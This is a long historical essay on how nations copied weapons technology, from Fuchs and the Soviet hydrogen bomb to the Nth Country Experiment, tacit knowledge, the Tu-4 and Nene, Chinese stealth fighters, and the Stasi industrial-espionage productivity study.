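The Soviet Union tested the layer cake on 12 August 1953. It yielded about 400 kilotons, at the top of the range its designers had predicted, and an aircraft could carry it. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, remark that no bomb design has had such bad press and ask whether it was a step in the wrong direction. Critics usually complain that it couldn't be made much more powerful. Sakharov had rashly promised a more powerful version, and in November 1953 the government ordered one. He and his colleagues soon saw little future in this work, in which Fuchs had played no part, but the order stood until July 1955 and took up their time.

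At about the turn of the year, the laboratory gave up on the Tube. The Americans had reached the same conclusion about the Classical Super in 1950, at least three years earlier, and had kept it secret. Gorelik calls this negative result the simplest secret of the hydrogen bomb after Fuchs's arrest. It could have been stated in one sentence, and knowing it could have freed Zeldovich's group from work on the Tube years sooner.

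On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a sketch of a two-stage bomb, in which a fission bomb would compress a separate store of fusion fuel. The general approach was right, but they were wrong about how energy would pass between the stages, and they doubted that the bomb would work. On 1 March the United States carried out an enormous test called Bravo, and the news convinced the Soviet physicists that an effective method existed. It could not be the Tube, which they had just proved impossible, or a larger layer cake, so it had to have two stages. They found the missing mechanism in March and April and tested a bomb based on it on 22 November 1955.

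The Soviets had learned much less from an earlier American success, the test of the first US two-stage device, Mike, on 1 November 1952. A month later Beria wrote to the project's leaders, wrongly guessing that the Americans had tested a layer-cake device and telling them to work harder on their own. In 1952 the Soviet teams still had several candidate designs, so they could not tell from news of an American success which one had worked. By March 1954 they had eliminated all but one. Knowing that a rival has succeeded is most useful to a country whose own research has already ruled out the alternatives.

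The dates below come from Goncharov, Bethe and Holloway.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government orders work on a hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | February 1950 | Less than a month |
| Physicists find the early design unworkable | 1950 | About the start of 1954 | 3 to 4 years |
| Physicists find the workable idea | Spring 1951 | March–April 1954 | 3 years |
| First test of a two-stage device | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
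| First hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union first |

The United States and the Soviet Union each took about 20 months to get from the idea for a workable hydrogen bomb to a test. The Soviet test came three years after the American one, a shorter gap than the four years between the two countries' first fission bombs, even though the Soviet Union had copied the fission bomb and had to find the workable hydrogen design itself. By the 1950s it already had the reactors, plants and experienced weapons laboratory that had taken most of the time to build in the 1940s.

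Goncharov goes further and claims that by 1955 the Soviet Union was level with the United States and in some respects ahead. He gives the layer cake much of the credit, because work on it had put the right fuel into production and given the laboratory proven methods of calculation. The final bomb's yield was within about 10 per cent of the prediction, while yields in the American tests of 1954 differed from predictions by a factor of two or more. But Goncharov was one of the bomb's designers, and he chose the points of comparison. The Americans had tested several two-stage weapons in 1954, more than a year before the first Soviet one.

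On balance, Fuchs probably sped up the Soviet hydrogen bomb, mostly by getting people to start work on it. This is not obvious, because his documents also kept good physicists busy with the Tube for years. But they also led the government to recruit Tamm's group, which was meant only to help with the Tube but produced the layer cake instead.

### Bethe against Teller

American physicists argued about this in 1952, when they knew almost nothing of the Soviet work. Bethe wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission on 28 May to dispute two claims, that the American programme had been slow and that Fuchs's information could have led the Russians straight to a usable bomb. If they had followed Fuchs, he wrote, "it must have led to the same failure." He attributed the workable design of 1951 to three accidents. Los Alamos had chosen one experiment over two alternatives, Teller had drawn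 a bold conclusion from it, and a way of producing the necessary compression had turned up at the right time. Bethe thought it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Russians had taken the same path.

Teller replied in August that physicists had discussed the main principle, radiation implosion, at the spring 1946 conference, which Fuchs had attended but Bethe had not. He considered the 1951 invention "a relatively slight modification" of ideas already in circulation, and thought the Russians might well be far ahead. He added that it was difficult to judge whether an invention was accidental, especially for someone who had not made it.

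Both men repeated their views in 1954, at the hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. Bethe called Teller's discovery a stroke of genius. Teller said it was neither great nor brilliant and that a determined effort could have produced the bomb in 1947. Each man's opinion of the invention suited his opinion of policy. If it took a genius and several accidents, as Bethe thought, the Russians were unlikely to repeat it soon and the United States had no need to rush. Teller saw it as only the next step, which meant that secrecy would not hold for long and the country's safety depended on working faster.

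Holloway reads Goncharov's account as vindicating Bethe on his central point. Soviet physicists worked on Fuchs's design until early 1954, and it led nowhere. But Teller was right that Fuchs had passed on the idea of radiation implosion. It was in the 1948 documents, though Fuchs later told the FBI that he had not revealed it. Soviet designers looked at his version, decided that a simpler arrangement would do, and kept his as a back-up that nobody analysed. Radiation implosion would have solved their problem, but the idea stayed in their files for six years because they didn't yet know what the problem was.

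Teller judged the chances of a repeat better than Bethe did. The Soviet team reached the same idea three years after Teller. Bethe had thought that most scientists would have given up after the calculations of 1950, and that only Teller's stubborn faith kept the American programme going. The Soviet physicists of 1954 did not need such faith, because they had heard about the Bravo test. This makes the case weaker evidence for independent discovery than it first appears. Teller was wrong, however, to fear that the Russians were far ahead. In August 1952 they were a year from testing the layer cake and more than a year and a half from reaching Teller's idea.

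It is unclear from the archives whether Fuchs's forgotten hint helped. Gorelik treats Sakharov's discovery as independent and sides with Teller. Beria's refusal to show Tamm the documents is strong evidence that the layer cake was developed independently, but weaker evidence that the 1954 discovery was. Goncharov records that Beria changed his mind in March 1950 and had the material sent for Tamm to read, and Zeldovich, who shared in the 1954 discovery, had known it for longer. But the sketch of January 1954 shows that neither Zeldovich nor Sakharov had yet seen how radiation could be used, so if the hint did help, it was after almost everyone had stopped thinking about it.

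### What fallout can reveal

A nuclear test releases physical evidence as well as news. Before the Russian archives opened, Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the Soviet Union had learned the secret of the hydrogen bomb by analysing fallout from Mike, the 1952 American test, because the debris shows that the fuel was very strongly compressed. Bethe told them that a competent group could "definitely" have profited from the debris, and he thought such a group would have needed about three years, the time between Mike and the Soviet test. Bush and Oppenheimer had wanted to postpone Mike partly for this reason, and officials held Oppenheimer's advice against him at his 1954 security hearing.

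The theory fits the dates well but not the documents. If Soviet designers had learned about compression from the debris in 1952, they probably would not have continued with the Tube for another year, or have got the mechanism wrong in January 1954. Holloway accepts Goncharov's evidence that they learned nothing of interest from Mike. Whether they learned anything from Bravo is less certain, because Goncharov says only that the physicists used all the information they had.

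Fallout from a nuclear test can reveal how the bomb was designed. Hirsch and Mathews found that the United States gave British scientists debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and that the British learned the key to the hydrogen bomb from it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how much a newcomer could do with published material alone. Officials worried that some "Nth country" might follow the first four nuclear powers. The laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible bomb with a "militarily significant" yield. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

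The physicists could use open literature and the laboratory's computers, but nothing classified. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, because its members' facial expressions might have given something away. The physicists rejected the simpler gun-type bomb partly because implosion was a more interesting problem, though two Livermore reviewers remarked that the Nth country's government might have preferred quick results.

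By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, Dobson and Selden had a design ready for a hypothetical test. James Frank, the Livermore physicist who edited the report, introduced their later briefings by calling the experiment a success. According to the National Security Archive, he also told them privately that their bomb would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima."

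The public evidence for this success is thin. The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), but removed the conclusions about whether the bomb would work. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, noticed that in the surviving text Livermore's calculations disagree with two of the physicists' figures, and that the reviewers thought confidence in the yield was unwarranted. He suspected the bomb would yield a few kilotons at most. Frank's introduction, which became public only recently, counts against Wellerstein's more sceptical reading, but it gives no yield either.

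Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory had picked people from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They acknowledged that they also started with an advantage over Los Alamos, because they knew that a bomb could be built and they could read twenty years of research published since 1945.

The costs in the report show that design was a small part of building a bomb. The plant to make the plutonium would have cost about $60 million, and running it would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Dobson and Selden had produced a set of drawings, but their Nth country would still have needed the plutonium and people who could shape it and cast the explosives without a fatal accident.

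### The *Progressive* case

Twelve years later Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance and little scientific training, worked out a good part of the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He read encyclopaedias and government publications, toured weapons plants and asked scientists questions, and then wrote an article on how the bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He wanted to show that the secrecy did little except stifle public debate.

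In March 1979 the government went to court to stop Morland's article from being published. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, whatever their sources. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he issued an injunction because wrongly allowing publication could be catastrophic. Anyone who read about the lawsuit in a newspaper could infer that Morland had got close to the truth, which the Livermore committee had tried to avoid revealing by communicating in writing. While the case went on, a researcher for the defence found reports containing classified weapons information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, another amateur, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The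 government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

Morland described a principle, and a state that wanted to use it would first have needed a working fission bomb to set off the fusion. Dobson and Selden had trusted their own fission design without a test but wrote that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing."

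## Why documents and samples are often not enough

Several countries began their bomb projects with a description of a weapon that had already exploded, an advantage Dobson and Selden's imaginary country lacked, and still needed years. In a 1995 essay, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that these projects took so long because much of weapons design is tacit knowledge, which a follower has to rebuild for itself.

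### The designers' judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including weapons designers and the computing experts who supported them. The interviewers had no security clearance and did not ask about particular weapons, but the designers could talk about how they did their work.

Written knowledge was not enough even for these designers, who by the late 1980s had computer programs of up to a million lines, the fastest machines in the world and decades of test results. They said the programs still left out major pieces of physics and had to be adjusted to fit past tests. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

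Designers relied on what they called judgement, a sense of which parts of a program to trust and which departures from the plan would matter. New designers learned it by working beside older ones. One designer tried to put it all into a classified textbook and found he couldn't, because "it's too dynamic".

The factories also depended on designers' judgement. Some of a weapon's thousands of parts always got nicked or scratched during production, and discarding or testing every damaged one would have cost too much. So the factories described the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it was harmless. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. A spy who had copied every past decision could still have been unable to judge new damage.

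These designers had a motive for stressing judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and their case was stronger the more their work depended on experience gained from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few who favoured a ban also stressed judgement, as did the computing experts, who might have been expected to claim that their programs were sufficient. A bigger limitation of this evidence is that nearly all of them had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. A follower building its first bomb can use a larger, heavier design that tolerates more error.

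### Programmes that began with someone else's design

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how the bomb had spread. A follower can copy documents quickly, but there is no reason to expect it to rebuild skills faster than the leader first built them. If skills matter, followers with good documents should still take about as long as the leader did, and may build something slightly different from what they meant to copy.

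At first sight, the record fits this. Every later programme seems to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project. When Khariton asked for 70 people for the Soviet weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed several times that number. His physicists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 the government gave him an experienced mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, as a deputy. But the supply of plutonium probably set the date of the Soviet test, so the length of the whole project is weak evidence of how hard the design was. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this problem affects almost all their cases, since almost every country had to produce its own fissile material while it designed the bomb.

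Their one exception is Livermore, which could draw on American stocks. It opened in September 1952, and its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written, although few of them had designed a weapon before. Their first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first was too weak to destroy the tower that held the bomb. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened, partly because it had chosen to try new designs rather than copy old ones.

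Pakistan fits the theory better, though the evidence is second-hand. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb tested in 1966, and that Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. Iraq bought specialised machines, measuring instruments and relevant computer programs from Western companies, but had not settled on a practical design by the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors found that it was short of skilled people.

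Some of the historical record counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. As far as they could tell, every country after the United States had succeeded with its first test, which is surprising if the necessary skills are so hard to acquire. North Korea has since been an exception, with a very weak explosion in 2006. Most followers also moved on to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States did. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, the United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. The Soviet figure counts to the layer cake test. Counting to the two-stage bomb of 1955 makes it six years, still less than the American figure. The need for tacit knowledge seems to delay a follower most on its first weapon, before it has an experienced laboratory.

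### How a leader can lose what it knew

Skills that documents don't capture are lost when the people who have them retire without training anyone. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented. If every country stopped designing and making them for perhaps two generations, textbooks and drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention.

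They did not claim that this would be as hard as the first time. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, the civilian nuclear industry would preserve many of the skills, and a new programme could buy equipment that Los Alamos had to invent. They also could not rule out someone with illicit fissile material taking short cuts to a crude weapon.

The United States has since suffered a small loss of this kind. It needed more of a material codenamed Fogbank to refurbish old warheads, but it had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that recovering the process took ten years and cost more than $90 million, even though the United States was copying its own work and could use its own archives without having to spy on anyone.

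### Britain

Britain had people with the relevant experience as well as information. More than twenty scientists from its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, across many of its divisions, and several had central roles. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the written records stayed behind. When Britain began its own project in 1947, the returned scientists wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to reproduce the Nagasaki bomb without repeating the work. Klaus Fuchs was especially useful. He remembered Los Alamos better than anyone because he had been reporting on it to Moscow, and he had taken papers with him.

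Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia in October 1952, after five years of work by a team that included Los Alamos veterans. The Soviet Union, which had no such veterans, had taken four years from receiving Fuchs's description. If a lack of experienced people were the main thing that slows a follower down, Britain should have taken much less time than the Soviet Union.

One explanation is that no member of the mission had seen all of the work. The British could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but they often didn't know how the Americans had made those parts, and their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was incomplete. A November 1944 plan allowed for fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

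The British also ended up with a different bomb. They thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off carrying a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. This worried their designers enough that they changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite this to support their view that copies drift away from the original, but the support is weak because the British changed the design deliberately, for safety.

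Some of the five years had more ordinary causes. Other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on fissile material than either superpower. British scientists also had to repeat experiments because they had left the numerical results at Los Alamos. The 1946 Act kept this ordinary written data from Britain more effectively than it could have kept it from the Soviet Union, which had spies. In the last year, plutonium was arriving late while the engineers were still solving problems of design and assembly, so neither was clearly the bottleneck. Britain's experience supports a modest version of the argument, since twenty veterans could tell the project what to aim for but it still needed a thousand people to reach that goal.

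### The B-29 and the Nene

The Soviet Union copied the American B-29, the most advanced bomber of the war, from actual aircraft. In the second half of 1944, three B-29s landed near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, still neutral in the war against Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to make an exact copy. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, kept one for reference and flew the third. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built about 850.

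Copying the B-29 exactly required a great deal of engineering. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to choose a new thickness for part after part without making the aircraft too heavy or too weak. Hundreds of factories and institutes had to learn to make instruments, electronics and materials that Soviet aircraft had not used before. The engineers used a Soviet engine instead of copying the American one, because Arkady Shvetsov's design bureau already had a suitable engine in development. The bureau had learned much of what it knew in the 1930s by building engines under licence from Wright, the American company that made the B-29's engines.

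The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of Boeing's B-29, first flew about 23 months after Stalin ordered it. Boeing had taken about 25 months from the prototype contract to the B-29's first flight, so copying the bomber was only slightly faster than developing it. Copying was probably much faster than what the Soviet Union could have done alone, because Tupolev's own design for a similar bomber was still on paper and depended on equipment that Soviet industry did not make. But the B-29 was already ageing by the time the copy was ready, and Boeing flew a jet bomber, the B-47, seven months after the first Tu-4 flew.

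In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union about 25 Nene jet engines, then among the most powerful in the world. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau copied the Nene without a licence and then developed a more powerful version. The MiG-15 fighter first flew at the end of 1947 with an imported Nene, and by November 1950 MiG-15s with Soviet-built engines were fighting American aircraft over Korea. Soviet engineers could easily measure a turbine blade, but they had to work out for themselves how to make its heat-resistant alloy, and early copies wore out quickly. They already had a trained workforce, because Soviet factories were producing copies of two captured German jet engines.

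In both cases the follower had a complete working sample and an industry that already made something similar. A generation later, Soviet engineers found Western computers harder to copy.

### Why complexity might make copying harder

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli accept that powers such as Stalin's Soviet Union could copy foreign weapons fairly easily. They argue that copying has since become harder because weapons are so much more complicated, and that this added complexity outweighs everything globalisation and hacking have done to spread information.

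In the 1930s a combat aircraft had hundreds of components. By the 1950s it had tens of thousands, and by the 2010s about 300,000. Each part may interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. With *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. In most pairs the two parts never affect each other, but designers have to find the pairs in which they do. Gilli and Gilli call this growth exponential. Counted in pairs, it rises with the square of the number of parts, which is slower but still fast enough to support their argument.

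Software has grown even more. By their figures, the F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Precision also matters more, since three screws sticking out an eighth of an inch from the surface can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

Gilli and Gilli say copying is worthwhile only if a follower can easily build up the capacity to use foreign designs and the leader's know-how spreads quickly. They think complexity has undermined both conditions.

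A century ago a country could use its ordinary industry to make weapons. The skills and machine tools used to make bicycles and sewing machines were also suited to making cars, and in the First World War carmakers went on to build aircraft engines. Rolls-Royce delivered a good one within a year of starting. Making a stealth fighter today requires laboratories, test ranges and specialists that civilian companies have no use for, and even an experienced aerospace firm may not understand shipbuilding. A follower therefore needs more absorptive capacity than it used to, and of a much more specific kind. For example, Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

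Know-how is also spread across more people than it used to be. One engineer could once carry the essentials of an aircraft to another country in his head. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector from a project the size of the F-35 can bring only a small part of the know-how. Even Kelly Johnson, probably the most admired aircraft designer in America, believed the F-117 would never fly, because he judged its shape without considering the flight-control software that other people had spent twenty years developing.

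The Japanese F-2 fighter is a good example because Japan had enough money and engineers. Japan was a world leader in high technology, had worked with American companies on weapons for decades, and based the F-2 on the American F-16. Yet the F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much to build.

### The *Dreadnought* and the F-22

To test the theory, Gilli and Gilli compared Germany and China, two rising powers that each faced a weapon far more advanced than their own. They chose cases that should favour the opposite view, because China had much more help than Germany.

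| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's weapon enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's earlier experience | Slightly more than a decade of building battleships | Soviet aircraft designs of the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to foreign know-how | Limited, and partly ignored | Stolen files, a crashed F-117, foreign partners and imported engines |
| Follower's economic growth during the period studied | 88 per cent | 3,092 per cent |
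| Result, according to Gilli and Gilli | Equal or better ships in three to five years | An inferior aircraft after about twenty years |

HMS *Dreadnought* carried only big guns, used turbines for speed and made every earlier battleship obsolete. The German navy had known about the idea since 1903, but its yards kept designing older types until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, obstructed research on turbines because he feared losing support at home if ships became more expensive.

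Once Germany decided to respond, it caught up quickly. By 1910–11 its companies, including some without a foreign partner, could build modern turbines. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected about as well as eight inches of British plate, and the German chemical industry made better gun propellant. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 per cent.

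China began work on the J-20, its first stealth fighter, in the late 1990s. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. The air force commissioned the J-20 in 2017, but it was easier to detect than the American F-22, partly because of small extra wings near its nose, and its engines were worse. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015.

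China had trouble copying even older aircraft. It broke a licence agreement and built its own version of the Russian Su-27, but the copy's engines at one point needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original. The J-15, copied from a Russian naval fighter, could take off from a carrier's ramp with only half its fuel or only four missiles.

Gilli and Gilli also argue that China saved little money. They quote prices of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, although those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent. Both ranges are weak evidence of what espionage saved, because stolen designs mainly reduce development costs, and the price of each aircraft also depends on wages and on how many the factory builds.

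A 2017 American study found that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion. Some of that money would have gone to tools and suppliers rather than to rebuilding lost skills, but a foreign imitator would have to pay for tools and suppliers too.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Gilli and Gilli debated the article with the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal. The article quotes Horowitz as an example of the view that specific technologies are not difficult to copy.

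Another critic, Robert Farley, objected to the choice of cases in his Diplomat article *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He argued that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, while stealth came from new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship first but built theirs more slowly. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern parallel, since they also combine existing technologies and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth.

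Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth was not so new either. Engineers had tried to reduce radar reflections in the Second World War, and a Soviet physicist published the theory in a scientific journal in 1962. If published science and stolen files were enough, they argued, other countries should have matched American stealth long before. This is a good answer on stealth, but it does not rebut Farley's own example. If China can build excellent guided weapons but struggles with fighters, complexity does not protect every advanced weapon equally, since a missile has fewer parts to fit together and has to work only once.

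Another weakness of the comparison is that Gilli and Gilli rate both followers as starting with low absorptive capacity, even though their own account shows that Germany had some of the best steel and chemical companies in the world. China in the 1990s was a poor country with an outdated aircraft industry. Germany might have caught up faster mainly because it was better prepared, and a follower as well prepared as Germany might have done better against the F-22 than China did. The F-2 suggests that such a follower would still have struggled, though it is only one case.

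The lag should also be compared with the leader's own development time. Britain took about two years to design and build the *Dreadnought*, and Germany commissioned its first equivalent, the *Nassau*, in October 1909, almost three years after the British ship. The United States took about twenty years to develop the F-22, and China commissioned the J-20 twelve years after the F-22 entered service. The lag grew from three years to twelve, but the leader's development time grew even more. Complexity slows leaders and imitators alike, so a longer lag does not by itself prove that copying has become less worthwhile. Comparing the two fighter projects supports Gilli and Gilli's argument better. The J-20 took about as long as the F-22 from start to service and was still a worse aircraft, so even if espionage sped up the Chinese project, it did not make it much faster than the American one.

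### Chinese fighters since 2019

Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, not that it would fail. China has since made progress on much of what they listed as unsolved in early 2019. From about 2021, new J-20s flew with an improved Chinese engine, the WS-10, instead of Russian ones. By 2025, outside analysts thought China had well over 200 J-20s, more than the 187 F-22s the United States built for service. Since 2023, there have been reports of a J-20 flying with the WS-15, the more powerful engine originally meant for the aircraft.

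China has also developed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and in 2025 it launched the naval version by catapult from its newest aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*. In December 2024, two new tailless Chinese aircraft were seen flying, three months before the United States chose Boeing to build its own next fighter, the F-47. No foreign air force had anything like the two tailless aircraft in service for China to copy, although stolen American research may have contributed to them.

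The experts whom Gilli and Gilli quoted in 2019 were too pessimistic about the near-term prospects for Chinese engines. Their prediction that catching up would take a long time has held up better. China began work on the WS-10 in the 1980s, and the engine took more than thirty years to become standard in the country's best fighter, the J-20. Nobody outside the two air forces can say how the J-20 now compares with the F-22, because the aircraft's radar signatures, software and engine performance are secret. Even if the J-20 does match the F-22, China will have caught up with an aircraft that entered service in 2005.

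The dates also limit how much stolen data can explain. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, more than a decade after work on it began. The 2007 theft came late in its design, and the 2011 theft came too late to affect the first prototype's basic shape. Gilli and Gilli stress that early design choices largely determine how well an aircraft will perform. Stolen files could have helped more with the J-35 and with the J-20's coatings, sensors and software, which engineers kept changing afterwards.

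Engines are the best evidence that China's own work mattered more than foreign samples. China had examined foreign engines for decades, had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans from the 1970s onward and imported Russian engines to take apart, but still could not make a reliable equivalent. Its engines improved after years of heavy spending, explosions and redesign. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, a January 2014 paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed the general improvement in Chinese products to better domestic production combined with access to foreign technology, and named foreign investment as the largest source of that technology. Western aircraft companies had trained Chinese workers openly, and manufacturing was no longer an obstacle. According to the paper, Chinese applied research was still too weak to build modern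 weapons outside a few areas, such as missiles.

That research has become stronger since 2007, which may make stolen data more useful to China than it was then. Gilli and Gilli conceded in The Washington Post that a stolen detail might be the turning point for a country in the final stages of developing a weapon.

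## Whether stolen technology replaces or strengthens domestic research

A country with good laboratories gets more out of the technology it steals, but officials who can steal technology have less reason to pay for laboratories. If they cut research for that reason, their engineers will understand less of the technology stolen later, so successful spying can eventually make further spying less useful.

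Whether stolen technology strengthens domestic research depends largely on what the government does with the money it saves. Suppose a ministry could develop a machine tool for 100 million marks, or copy one from stolen drawings for 40 million. If it spends the other 60 million on research into a better machine, the theft has strengthened domestic research. If it withdraws that money from research, its engineers practice copying instead of designing. In Stalin's atomic project, research grew alongside theft because he was also spending heavily on physics. In East Germany, theft seems to have replaced some research.

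### The Stasi's records

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had a department that spied on Western science and industry. Estimates of its staff in the late 1980s range from about 260 to 400. The department became more important as Western countries tightened the export controls they coordinated through a committee called CoCom. Most of its informants were engineers and other mid-level salaried employees, such as Peter Köhler, who worked for Texas Instruments.

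The Stasi kept a database of each item its informants sent, which survived the collapse of East Germany by luck. It lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with the date, the informant's code name and keywords describing the contents. One informant, "Froebel", supplied 5,344 items in eight years, and the twenty most productive informants supplied more than a fifth of the total.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records for 1970–1989 to estimate what the spying was worth. To match each item to an industry, they assigned the 2,000 most common keywords, where possible, to 16 industries. One item had keywords including "microelectronics", "plasma physics" and "crystal growing", so they counted it once for electronics and once for chemicals. An item on bucket-wheel excavators matched no industry because its keywords were too rare. They dropped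 the unmatched items, about 19 per cent of the total, which left 151,627.

### How the study measured the effect

The study's measure of success is total factor productivity (TFP), the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If two factories have the same workers and machines and one makes twice as much, its TFP is twice as high. In symbols:

TFP = output ÷ (capital^a × labour^(1 − a))

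The exponent *a* is the share of the industry's income that goes to the owners of capital. Better technology raises TFP, but so do better management and a reliable supply of parts, which East German factories often lacked.

For each industry, Glitz and Meyersson calculated the gap between the logarithms of West and East German TFP. They then estimated this equation:

change in the gap over three years = b × (stolen items ÷ output) + c × patents gap + d × starting gap + industry effect + year effect + error

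The stolen items are those that arrived in the three years before the change. Dividing them by output adjusts for the size of the industry. The patents gap is a proxy for the difference in open research between the two countries, and the starting gap accounts for the tendency of backward industries to catch up anyway. The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, such as textiles and chemicals, and the year effect removes shocks that hit every industry at once. If *b* is negative, industries that received more stolen information than usual later closed more of the gap.

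The estimate of *b* was −0.052. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* reports that the flow had a standard deviation, or typical departure from the average, of 1.4 items per million euros of output. An increase of that size therefore narrowed the log gap by 7.3 percentage points over three years, or 4.9 per cent of the average gap. Across industries, the flow ranged from 0.18 items per million euros in food and tobacco to 5.3 in computers and electronics.

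### Whether spying caused the improvement

The Stasi chose its targets, which could distort the estimate. If it spied most for industries in which the government was also investing heavily, the estimated effect of spying would include some of the effect of that investment. If it concentrated on industries in trouble, spying would look less useful than it was.

To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson used two instrumental variables, which are sources of variation in spying that should have no other connection to an industry's prospects. The first predicts later flows from what informants already active in 1970 covered that year and how much they later sent in total, so a decision in 1980 to target a promising industry can't affect how the predicted total is divided between industries. The second relies on productive informants who stopped reporting, usually for reasons unrelated to East German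 productivity. The flow to the industries they had covered then fell.

| Method | Estimate of *b* | Narrowing of the log gap per standard deviation | Probability of a result this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.052 | 7.3 points | 1% |
| Informants active in 1970 | −0.072 | 10 points | 15% |
| Informants who stopped | −0.120 | 17 points | 15% |

Both instruments give larger estimates than the ordinary regression, which suggests that the Stasi did tend to help industries in trouble, but these estimates are much less certain. The study has 240 observations, but they are overlapping three-year periods in only 16 industries, so Glitz and Meyersson calculated p-values with a bootstrap method designed for small numbers of groups. Only the ordinary regression's estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

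The ordinary estimate changes little when the method changes. *b* stays between −0.042 and −0.054 across the appendix's twenty ways of calculating TFP, which use different assumptions about capital and depreciation. It also barely changes when the three-year periods do not overlap. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson checked whether East German spying was also associated with changes in the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, where it should have had no effect, and found that it was not.

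Other checks are less reassuring. The effect is too small to distinguish from zero if the study divides the stolen items by the number of workers instead of by output, or uses the raw number of items. It is also weaker without computers and electronics. For output per worker, a simpler measure of productivity, leaving out that industry cuts the estimate from −0.039 to −0.025, a result that could easily be due to chance. Using the informants who stopped reporting as an instrument gives the wrong sign for one-year changes, though this instrument predicts flows poorly over such short periods. The records therefore support a real benefit from spying, but its size depends a good deal on electronics and on how one measures the flow.

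### What East Germany gained

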